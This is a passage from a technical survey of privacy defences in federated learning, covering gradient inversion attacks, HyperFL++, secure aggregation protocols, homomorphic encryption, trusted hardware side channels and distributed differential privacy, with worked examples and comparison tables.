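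The noise grows during training, with the largest change to a pixel rising from 19% to 52% of the brightest pixel's value. Outpost instead perturbs less over time. Jiang and colleagues assume that clients also share their batch normalisation statistics, which become more accurate as training goes on and so help the attacker more.

Tests of the method used nine clients, with chest X-rays and retinal photographs as data. The attacker used an image generator. F1 is a classification score, where 1 is perfect.

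| Defence | F1, X-rays | SSIM, X-rays | F1, retinas | SSIM, retinas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.978 | 0.486 | 0.870 | 0.411 |
| Differential privacy | 0.860 | 0.464 | 0.798 | 0.409 |
| Sparsification | 0.968 | 0.437 | 0.861 | 0.410 |
| Soteria | 0.973 | 0.490 | 0.862 | 0.405 |
| Outpost | 0.972 | 0.491 | 0.862 | 0.403 |
| Shadow defence | 0.967 | 0.286 | 0.861 | 0.245 |

The shadow defence was the only one that clearly hindered the attack, and it lowered F1 by about 0.01 on both datasets. The other defences made so little difference that their settings may have been too weak for a useful comparison.

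The trade-off also occurs within a single image. In the areas that mattered most to the X-ray classifier, the SSIM fell from 0.788 to 0.507, so they were still fairly recognisable. More noise would hide these areas better, but the classifier needs them. In a scan, they may also contain the patient's most sensitive information.

An attacker who knows the method might be able to undo part of it. The formulas compute the noise map from the picture and its reconstruction, with no random draw, then spread out the values in a way that Jiang and colleagues describe as hard to reverse without knowing the mapping. An adaptive attacker would know the mapping, and could compute a noise map for each dummy picture, add it, and compare the resulting gradient with the shared one. The attacker would still have to guess the generator and the client's settings, so the attack might not work well, but the two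 attacks in the main comparisons, from 2021 and 2023, do not test this approach.

Refiner, which Fan and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces the picture more thoroughly. The client searches for a picture that looks different from the original but produces a similar gradient for the model's most important weights. This similarity keeps the update useful, but it also gives the attacker a reason to look for other pictures with a similar gradient, including the original.

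### Sharing a network that generates the model

A third approach changes what the client sends. In HyperFL++, which Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) presented in *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, each client splits its model in two. A feature extractor with weights $\theta_i$ summarises the picture, and a small classifier turns the summary into an answer. The client doesn't train $\theta_i$ directly. A second network, the hypernetwork $h$, generates these weights from a private list of 128 numbers, the embedding $v_i$:

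$$\theta_i = h(v_i;\, \varphi_i)$$

The client trains the hypernetwork's weights $\varphi_i$, the embedding and the classifier, but sends only $\varphi_i$ to the server. The server averages these weights across clients and sends the average back.

A hypernetwork is normally much larger than the network it generates. Guo and colleagues compress it by multiplying every entry of one short row of numbers by every entry of another to build each long row of weights, so two rows of 100 numbers can stand for 10,000. On CIFAR-10, a client sends 84,556 numbers per round, compared with 106,400 for ordinary FedAvg and 6.9 million for HyperFL, an earlier version.

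The table compares its accuracy with that of three other methods. pFedHN also uses a hypernetwork to give each client its own model, but offers no real protection. DP-FedAvg adds differential privacy noise, with $\varepsilon = 4$.

| Dataset and number of clients | FedAvg | pFedHN | HyperFL++ | DP-FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 | 70.0% | 70.2% | 71.8% | 29.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 76.2% | 80.1% | 74.8% | 32.0% |
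| CINIC-10, 20 | 57.0% | 63.9% | 65.9% | 27.3% |
| CINIC-10, 100 | 59.1% | 70.4% | 69.5% | 29.9% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that HyperFL++ avoids the usual trade-off, since it beats FedAvg in most tests. But 80% of each client's data came from a few classes, which gave a classifier trained for one client an advantage over a shared one. This gain from personalisation could hide a loss caused by the defence. Compared with pFedHN, which is also personalised, HyperFL++ did better with 20 clients and worse with 100, by 5.3 points on CIFAR-10. A cleaner test would give FedAvg private classifiers too, and then measure how much the hypernetwork raises or lowers accuracy.

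The privacy test used one attack, the 2020 method of Geiping and colleagues, on 50 images with a batch size of one. On CIFAR-10, SSIM fell from 0.64 with FedAvg to 0.28 with HyperFL++, about the same as with DP-FedAvg. On EMNIST it fell from 0.89 to 0.23.

Guo and colleagues argue that a server can't do much better. To search for the embedding, it would have to compute the hypernetwork's gradient, which requires the private classifier. Guessing all the feature extractor's weights instead would involve too many unknowns. They didn't test either claim with an attack.

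The server may be able to calculate the embedding directly, without searching for it. The hypernetwork is fully connected and takes the embedding as input, and the client shares the changes to the hypernetwork's weights. Dividing the first layer's weight gradient by its bias gradient therefore reveals the embedding, just as it reveals an input picture in an ordinary fully connected network. Larger batches don't prevent this, because every example in the batch uses the same embedding. If the layer had no biases, the server would still learn the embedding up to a scale factor.

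With the embedding and the hypernetwork's weights, the server can generate the client's feature extractor. It would still have to estimate both the picture and the classifier, which is much smaller than the feature extractor. The division is exact only after one local step. HyperFL++ clients take many steps and adjust the embedding as they go, so the server would get only an approximation of the embedding. Nobody has shown that this attack recovers pictures, but the embedding is too exposed for the defence to depend on its secrecy.

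### Larger batches and more local steps

Clients already choose a batch size and a number of local steps, and larger values of both usually make reconstruction harder. This protection can have no downside, or even save bandwidth, since FedAvg uses local steps to reduce the number of rounds.

How much a larger batch protects the data depends heavily on the network. In the PRECODE experiments, the attack on the undefended fully connected network reconstructed pictures almost perfectly from batches of 1, 8 and 16. On LeNet, the reconstructions got worse as the batch grew. Du and colleagues' proof that different batches can share a gradient doesn't help at ordinary batch sizes. A ResNet-18's gradient has about as many entries as 3,600 small colour pictures have pixel values, so only a batch larger than that would guarantee any ambiguity.

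Local steps protect in a different way, by hiding the individual gradients inside a total. They can also lower accuracy when clients have different data. Suppose a model has one weight, $w$, and two clients have the losses

$$L_1 = \tfrac12 (w - 1)^2, \qquad L_2 = \tfrac92 (w + 1)^2.$$

The average loss is lowest at $w = -0.8$, where it is 0.9. If each client takes one small step per round, training ends there. If each client instead trains until its own loss stops falling, the clients return 1 and −1, which the server averages to 0, where the loss is 2.5. More rounds don't help, because the clients return the same two values every time. Clients with similar data don't have this problem.

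Increasing the batch size also reduces the number of steps in each pass over the data. A client with 600 examples takes 12 steps per pass with batches of 50, but only one with a single batch of 600. To have both large batches and many steps, it must go through the same data repeatedly, and the attack in *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* exploits that repetition.

Neither setting gives much protection to a client with very little data. Jiang and colleagues represented the worst case by giving one of their nine clients a single image. That client's batch size is always one, and every local step uses the same image.

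## Hiding individual updates when they are combined

A server needs only the sum of the clients' updates to train a shared model, so clients can send accurate updates and use cryptography or special hardware to hide them until they are combined. This avoids most of the accuracy loss from perturbing each update, but it requires extra computation, communication and trust. The combined result can also reveal private data, and noise is still needed to limit this leakage.

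### Masks that cancel in the sum

Secure aggregation lets the server see the sum of the clients' updates but not any individual update. In the standard protocol, SecAgg (Bonawitz et al., 2017), each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

Suppose three clients have updates of 12, 30 and 7, and all arithmetic is modulo 100, so results wrap around to stay between 0 and 99. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 58, clients 1 and 3 share 25, and clients 2 and 3 share 91.

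| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | +58, +25 | 95 |
| 2 | 30 | −58, +91 | 63 |
| 3 | 7 | −25, −91 | 91 |
| Total | 49 | 0 | 249, which wraps to 49 |

Each number sent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99, whatever the update behind it, so the server learns only the total of 49. If clients 2 and 3 told the server their updates, it could subtract them from the total to find client 1's. No aggregation protocol that reveals the exact total can prevent this.

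A real update has millions of entries, so each pair of clients agrees on a short secret seed and expands it into a mask of the right length. The entries must also be whole numbers, so the clients round them. Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues (2026) found in *DisAgg* that this rounding has a negligible effect on the model if each entry can take at least $2^{32}$ values.

### When clients drop out

Phones often lose their connection during a round. If client 3 disconnects before sending anything, the server adds 95 and 63 and gets 58 after wrapping, although the two remaining updates sum to 42. The extra 16 comes from the masks that client 3's message would have cancelled.

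SecAgg handles dropouts by having each client split its secrets into shares and give them to the other clients. If enough clients remain, they can help the server rebuild the missing masks. But a client that seems to have dropped out may only be slow, and the server could then unmask its late message. Each client therefore also adds a mask of its own. The other clients reveal the shares of a client's pairwise masks if it dropped out, and only the shares of its own mask if it stayed.

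Rebuilding masks can take a long time. In a test in *AHSecAgg and TSKG* (2023), 150 of 500 clients dropped out. To compute a single sum, the server had to rebuild 52,500 masks, one for each pairing of a missing client with a remaining one, and generate about 2.6 billion random numbers. This took 9,422 seconds, or more than two and a half hours.

Newer protocols reduce this work. In SecAgg+, each client shares masks with only a few others. In *OPA* (2024), each client sends one message per round, and a small committee of clients helps the server remove the combined mask. DisAgg, by Mehmood and colleagues, replaces the masks with secret sharing among the committee members, who send the server only the sums of their shares.

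The table shows how the work grows with the number of clients $N$, the number of entries $M$ and the size of the committee $A$, leaving out constant factors. The security setting $\lambda$ is typically 2,048.

| Protocol | Work for an ordinary client | Work for the server |
|---|---|---|
| SecAgg | $MN + N^2$ | $MN^2$ |
| SecAgg+ | $M\log N + \log^2 N$ | $MN\log N + N\log^2 N$ |
| OPA | $\lambda M + A$ | $NM + A\log A$ |
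| DisAgg | $M\log A$ | $M\log A$ |

Mehmood and colleagues report that DisAgg was 4.6 times as fast as OPA for 100,000 clients on 5G connections, each with an update of 100,000 entries. They timed the computation and estimated the transfer times from typical connection speeds.

DisAgg moves much of the work to the committee. With a million clients and a million entries, the fastest setting would make each committee member download more than 12 gigabytes per round, compared with about 32 megabytes in OPA. A larger committee could reduce the download to 269 megabytes, and DisAgg would still be three times as fast as OPA. That is a large download for a phone. Committee members also don't contribute their own updates in the round they serve.

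*The communication cost of security and privacy in federated frequency estimation* (2022) proves that significant communication overhead is unavoidable in secure aggregation that tolerates dropouts.

### Adding encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets the server add numbers that it can't read. In Paillier's scheme, the public key contains a number $g$ and the product $n$ of two large primes. To encrypt $h$, a client picks a random number $r$ and computes

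$$c = g^h\, r^n \bmod n^2.$$

Multiplying two encrypted numbers adds the exponents of $g$, so the result is an encryption of the sum. With a toy key of $n = 15$ and $g = 16$, one client might encrypt 2 as 158 and another 4 as 223. The server multiplies these ciphertexts modulo 225 and gets 134, which decrypts to 6.

Dropouts are easier to handle because there are no masks to cancel, and the server can add up whatever arrives. If only the clients can decrypt, the server doesn't see even the sum. The main risk is that if every client holds the same private key, a single client working with the server can expose all the others' updates. Threshold encryption prevents this by splitting the key so that several clients must cooperate to decrypt, which means enough of them have to stay connected.

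Encryption also makes updates much larger. With a typical 2,048-bit $n$, each encrypted number takes 4,096 bits. Encrypting each entry of a ResNet-18 update separately would increase its size from 45 megabytes to 5.7 gigabytes. Packing about 50 entries into each encrypted number reduces this to about 115 megabytes.

Clients can also send their encrypted data to several servers, which train the model without seeing the data or the gradients. Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), in *SoK: Enhancing Cryptographic Collaborative Learning with Differential Privacy*, found that this could be 1,000 times slower than ordinary training. Protecting only the updates was about ten times faster, though combining them took up to 95% of the running time. Training on encrypted data can also lower accuracy slightly, because the servers have to approximate functions that are hard to compute under encryption.

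### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer whose memory the owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The processor can prove which program is running inside, which is called remote attestation, so a client can check the program before letting it decrypt anything. The program then works on the decrypted numbers, so it needs no masks and runs far faster than computation on encrypted data.

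The clients have to trust the chip maker and hope that nobody finds a way round the protection. In *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers describe two weaknesses in their company's platform for federated learning and statistics, which uses this hardware. They illustrate them with a toy query that counts app use by type of phone.

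One weakness is the length of the encrypted messages between machines. An attacker first submits fake reports that mention only Android phones. If the next person's report is also about Reddit on Android, an early version of the system sends a 190-byte message. If it is about Reddit on an iPhone, the program adds a row to its table, and the message grows to 217 bytes. The attacker learns which phone the person has without decrypting anything. The amount of memory in use can reveal the same kind of information.

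Bell-Clark and colleagues pad the messages to random lengths, with enough randomness to guarantee differential privacy. For memory, they propose randomising when the table grows. Together, these fixes use extra bandwidth, memory and some of the privacy budget, but they don't reduce accuracy because they leave the counts unchanged. The timing of messages and the pattern of memory accesses remain open problems. Access patterns can reveal private information, as Kato and colleagues showed with an attack on sparse gradients that inferred labels from memory addresses.

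### What the sums and the model reveal

A server that sees only sums can still try to invert them. If 16 clients each send the summed gradient of eight examples, the total is exactly the summed gradient of a batch of 128. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered nearly all of a batch of that size from an untrained network, and secure aggregation wouldn't have stopped them. The server wouldn't know which client each picture came from, but a face or a name in the picture could identify the client. Other attacks do worse on large batches, so adding more clients usually helps.

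Comparing sums from different rounds can reveal more than a single sum. In the three-client example, suppose the server gets 49 in one round and 42 in the next, when client 3 is absent. If the other two clients' updates haven't changed, client 3's update must have been 7. Real updates change from round to round, so a server would need many rounds to get a good estimate. In 2021, Lam and colleagues showed how a server could separate individual updates from repeated sums, using the device statistics that operators collect to monitor training.

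Masks and encryption don't change what the final model has memorised, so they don't stop its users from testing whether a particular person's data was in the training set.

### A malicious server that isolates one client

A malicious server can defeat secure aggregation without breaking the cryptography. For example, it can send client 1 normal weights and send clients 2 and 3 weights that produce a zero gradient. The masks still cancel, but the sum is client 1's update.

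An attack called LOKI does something similar to all clients at once. The server gives each client a different set of working convolutional filters and sets the rest to zero, so that the clients' gradients occupy different positions in the sum. Gong and colleagues combined this approach with their own attack, ARES, on ten clients. The reconstructed images were almost perfect copies, with an average PSNR of 53.7 decibels when each client used 32 images and 51.9 when each used 64.

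Clients could block this kind of attack by comparing short fingerprints of their models before training, since the server should have sent them all the same model. This check wouldn't reveal a harmful model sent to every client, or a round that the server has filled with fake clients whose updates it already knows.

Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, propose that each client test the model itself. Before the real training starts, the client does the following:

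1. Train the model for five steps on 128 of its own examples.
2. After each step, record the mean, spread and largest value of the weights and biases in the layers that attacks usually change, and of the outputs of some batch normalisation layers.
3. Compute how many standard deviations each new value lies from the earlier ones.
4. Skip the round if any result is above a threshold.

The test took less than a second on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. Under one known attack, the score for the last layer's biases was about $10^{11}$, while an ordinary ResNet-18 scored below 4,000 throughout training. Some of the other scores under the same attack were about 2,000, which is within the normal range, so subtler attacks could go undetected.

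Wang and Li argue that an attack can't be both powerful and hard to detect. The stealthiest one they consider, SEER, hides its changes by training the malicious weights instead of setting them by hand. But it relies on batch normalisation, which many newer networks don't use, and several local training steps tend to undo its changes. ARES, which appeared later, doesn't alter the architecture but leaves conspicuous patterns, such as a layer whose rows are all identical. Wang and Li's main results cover only one attack, so it isn't clear how well their test would detect ARES.

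Such checks also rely on the client's software being independent of the server. On a phone, the same company often writes the software for both. The checks can then protect against an intruder who takes over the server, but not against a company that wants to attack its own users.

### Why the placement of noise matters

An exact sum can't satisfy differential privacy, because someone who knows 99 of 100 updates could subtract them from the sum to get the last one. The sum therefore needs noise, and DP-SGD's accounting determines the standard deviation of that noise, $s$.

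A trusted server adds noise with standard deviation $s$ once, to the sum of the updates. Under secure aggregation, each of the $K$ clients can add noise with standard deviation $s/\sqrt K$ before masking its update. The variances of independent noise add up, so the noise in the sum has variance $K \times s^2/K = s^2$, the same as with a trusted server. Without secure aggregation, the server sees every update, so each one needs noise with standard deviation $s$, and the noise in the sum has variance $Ks^2$.

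| Arrangement | Noise added by each client | Noise in the sum | Noise in the sum, $K = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted server | 0 | $s$ | $s$ |
| Secure aggregation | $s/\sqrt K$ | $s$ | $s$ |
| Each update protected alone | $s$ | $s\sqrt K$ | $10s$ |

For 100 clients, secure aggregation cuts the standard deviation of the noise in the sum by a factor of ten. The damage to training depends on the variance, which falls by a factor of 100. An average over 100 clients with secure aggregation is as precise as one over 10,000 clients that protect their updates separately. The difference has mattered in practice. Capano and colleagues describe a Google telemetry system with local noise that missed a signal common to a million users, despite billions of reports.

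Sharing the noise among clients has weaknesses. If 20 of the 100 clients drop out, the remaining noise is only $0.89s$. Clients who work with the server can also subtract the noise they added. To keep the guarantee even if half of the clients do this, each client has to add $s/\sqrt{50}$, which raises the noise in the sum to $1.41s$ if everyone is honest.

The protection also depends on the masks. If a malicious server isolates one client out of 100, that client's update carries only a tenth of the intended noise, and its privacy loss $\rho$ is 100 times as high as planned.

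### Noise made of whole numbers

Masked updates consist of whole numbers, so the noise must too. Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021) solved this with the distributed discrete Gaussian mechanism, which draws each noise value $x$ from the whole numbers with probability proportional to

$$e^{-x^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

Each client does the following:

1. Clip the update and apply a random rotation that all clients share. This spreads the update's length evenly, so that no single entry is very large.
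2. Scale the entries up and round them stochastically to whole numbers.
3. Add discrete Gaussian noise to each entry.
4. Wrap the result around to fit the allowed range, mask it and send it.

The server adds up the messages, then undoes the scaling and the rotation. A sum of discrete Gaussians isn't exactly a discrete Gaussian, but Kairouz and colleagues proved that the difference is tiny when the noise isn't too small.

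If the range is too small, the sum of the clients' entries can wrap around and give a wrong result. Sixteen bits give 65,536 values, so 100 clients are sure to avoid this only if each entry stays within about 327 of zero. Coarser rounding keeps the entries small but adds error, and a larger range takes more bits. In the experiments, fewer than 16 bits per entry were enough to match the accuracy reached when a trusted server adds the noise.

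Later mechanisms use other kinds of noise. One is Skellam noise, the difference between two random counts. The sum of several clients' Skellam noise is also Skellam noise, which simplifies the proof. Another method uses encryption that already contains small random errors, and also uses those errors as the privacy noise. Of the 22 systems in Capano and colleagues' review, only 27% protect everything a user contributes, while the rest protect single records.

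### Google's keyboard and other deployed systems

Google's earlier system for training keyboard models computed gradients on phones and used secure aggregation with distributed noise to limit what the server could see. Its replacement uses trusted hardware. According to Google Research, it works as follows:

1. The phone checks a public log for the programs that may use its data.
2. It encrypts its training data so that only those programs can decrypt it, and uploads it.
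3. Protected machines in the data centre train the model, adding noise to each step.
4. Only the noisy model leaves the protected machines.

Anyone can read the training program in the public log and check how it provides the privacy guarantee. With the earlier system, users couldn't verify what happened on the server.

The new system also collects data from more phones. While training a Japanese model, the earlier system used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones in 38 days. Many of the others never got a turn or lost their connection before finishing. The new system collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days and used all of it.

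Having all the data in advance improves the privacy-utility trade-off, because the program can spread each phone's contributions evenly over training. The earlier system had to use whichever phones were available at the time. These are the figures for an English model after 5,000 rounds with 6,500 phones in each:

| | Earlier system | Trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds that used the same phone | 8 | 3 |
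| Fewest rounds between two uses | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed for $\rho = 0.232$ | 9.54 | 5.16 |

The new system needs 46% less noise for the same guarantee. In its live keyboard trial, Google used the improvement to cut $\rho$ by two-thirds without slowing people's typing. At $\delta = 10^{-10}$, this lowers $\varepsilon$ from about 8.3 to 4.7. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

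In exchange, phones now upload their training data instead of gradients. If someone broke the hardware's protection, they could read what people had typed without inverting gradients. The decryption keys expire after a set time, such as 30 days, which limits how much data would be exposed.

Google first used this hardware to collect statistics. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model summarises private data inside the hardware and only noisy totals leave it. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), Google has used the approach to find new words that people type and to count the kinds of recordings they make in Android's Recorder app. Apple combines secure aggregation with differential privacy to learn which scenes iPhone users often photograph.

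### Efficiency as a third cost

*Trading Off Privacy, Utility and Efficiency in Federated Learning* tries to prove that a defence must give up something even if accuracy doesn't suffer. It extends the no-free-lunch theorem with a third term, the efficiency loss $\varepsilon_e$, which is the average increase in communication or training cost:

$$C_1 \le \varepsilon_p + \frac{C_2}{2}\,\varepsilon_u + \frac{C_3}{2}\,\varepsilon_e, \qquad C_3 = \frac{e^{2\xi}-1}{2\kappa}$$

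As before, $C_1$ is the leakage without a defence, $\varepsilon_p$ the leakage with one and $\varepsilon_u$ the utility loss. The theorem is the average of two inequalities, one relating privacy to utility and the other relating privacy to efficiency. The constant $\kappa$ comes from an assumption that protected messages tend to take more resources to send than raw ones. This assumption already contains part of the theorem's conclusion.

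The assumption doesn't fit every defence. The paper applies it to pruning and derives a minimum increase in communication, although pruning normally reduces communication by sending fewer entries. The three-part theorem also doesn't cover Paillier encryption or secret sharing, because its assumption about utility fails for both. The inequality for privacy and efficiency still applies to Paillier encryption, but it gives a very weak lower bound. If $\kappa$ is one megabyte and $\xi = 5$, the lower bound on extra communication for perfect privacy is at most 75 bytes, whereas encrypting each entry of a ResNet-18 separately adds more than five gigabytes.

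The measured overheads are better evidence that these defences replace the loss of accuracy with other burdens. Clients can hide their updates from an honest-but-curious server with almost no loss of accuracy if they accept the extra communication or trust the hardware. Protecting people from anyone who sees the final model still requires the noise $s$, and secure aggregation only avoids multiplying it by $\sqrt K$.

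That saving is large for a company with millions of phones, but for a group of five hospitals $\sqrt K$ is only about 2.2. If the guarantee covers each hospital's whole dataset, averaging over five updates does little to reduce even the smaller noise $s$, so the model may learn very little. The hospitals can still use secure aggregation without noise to hide their individual updates from the server, but they then have no formal guarantee about what the trained model reveals.
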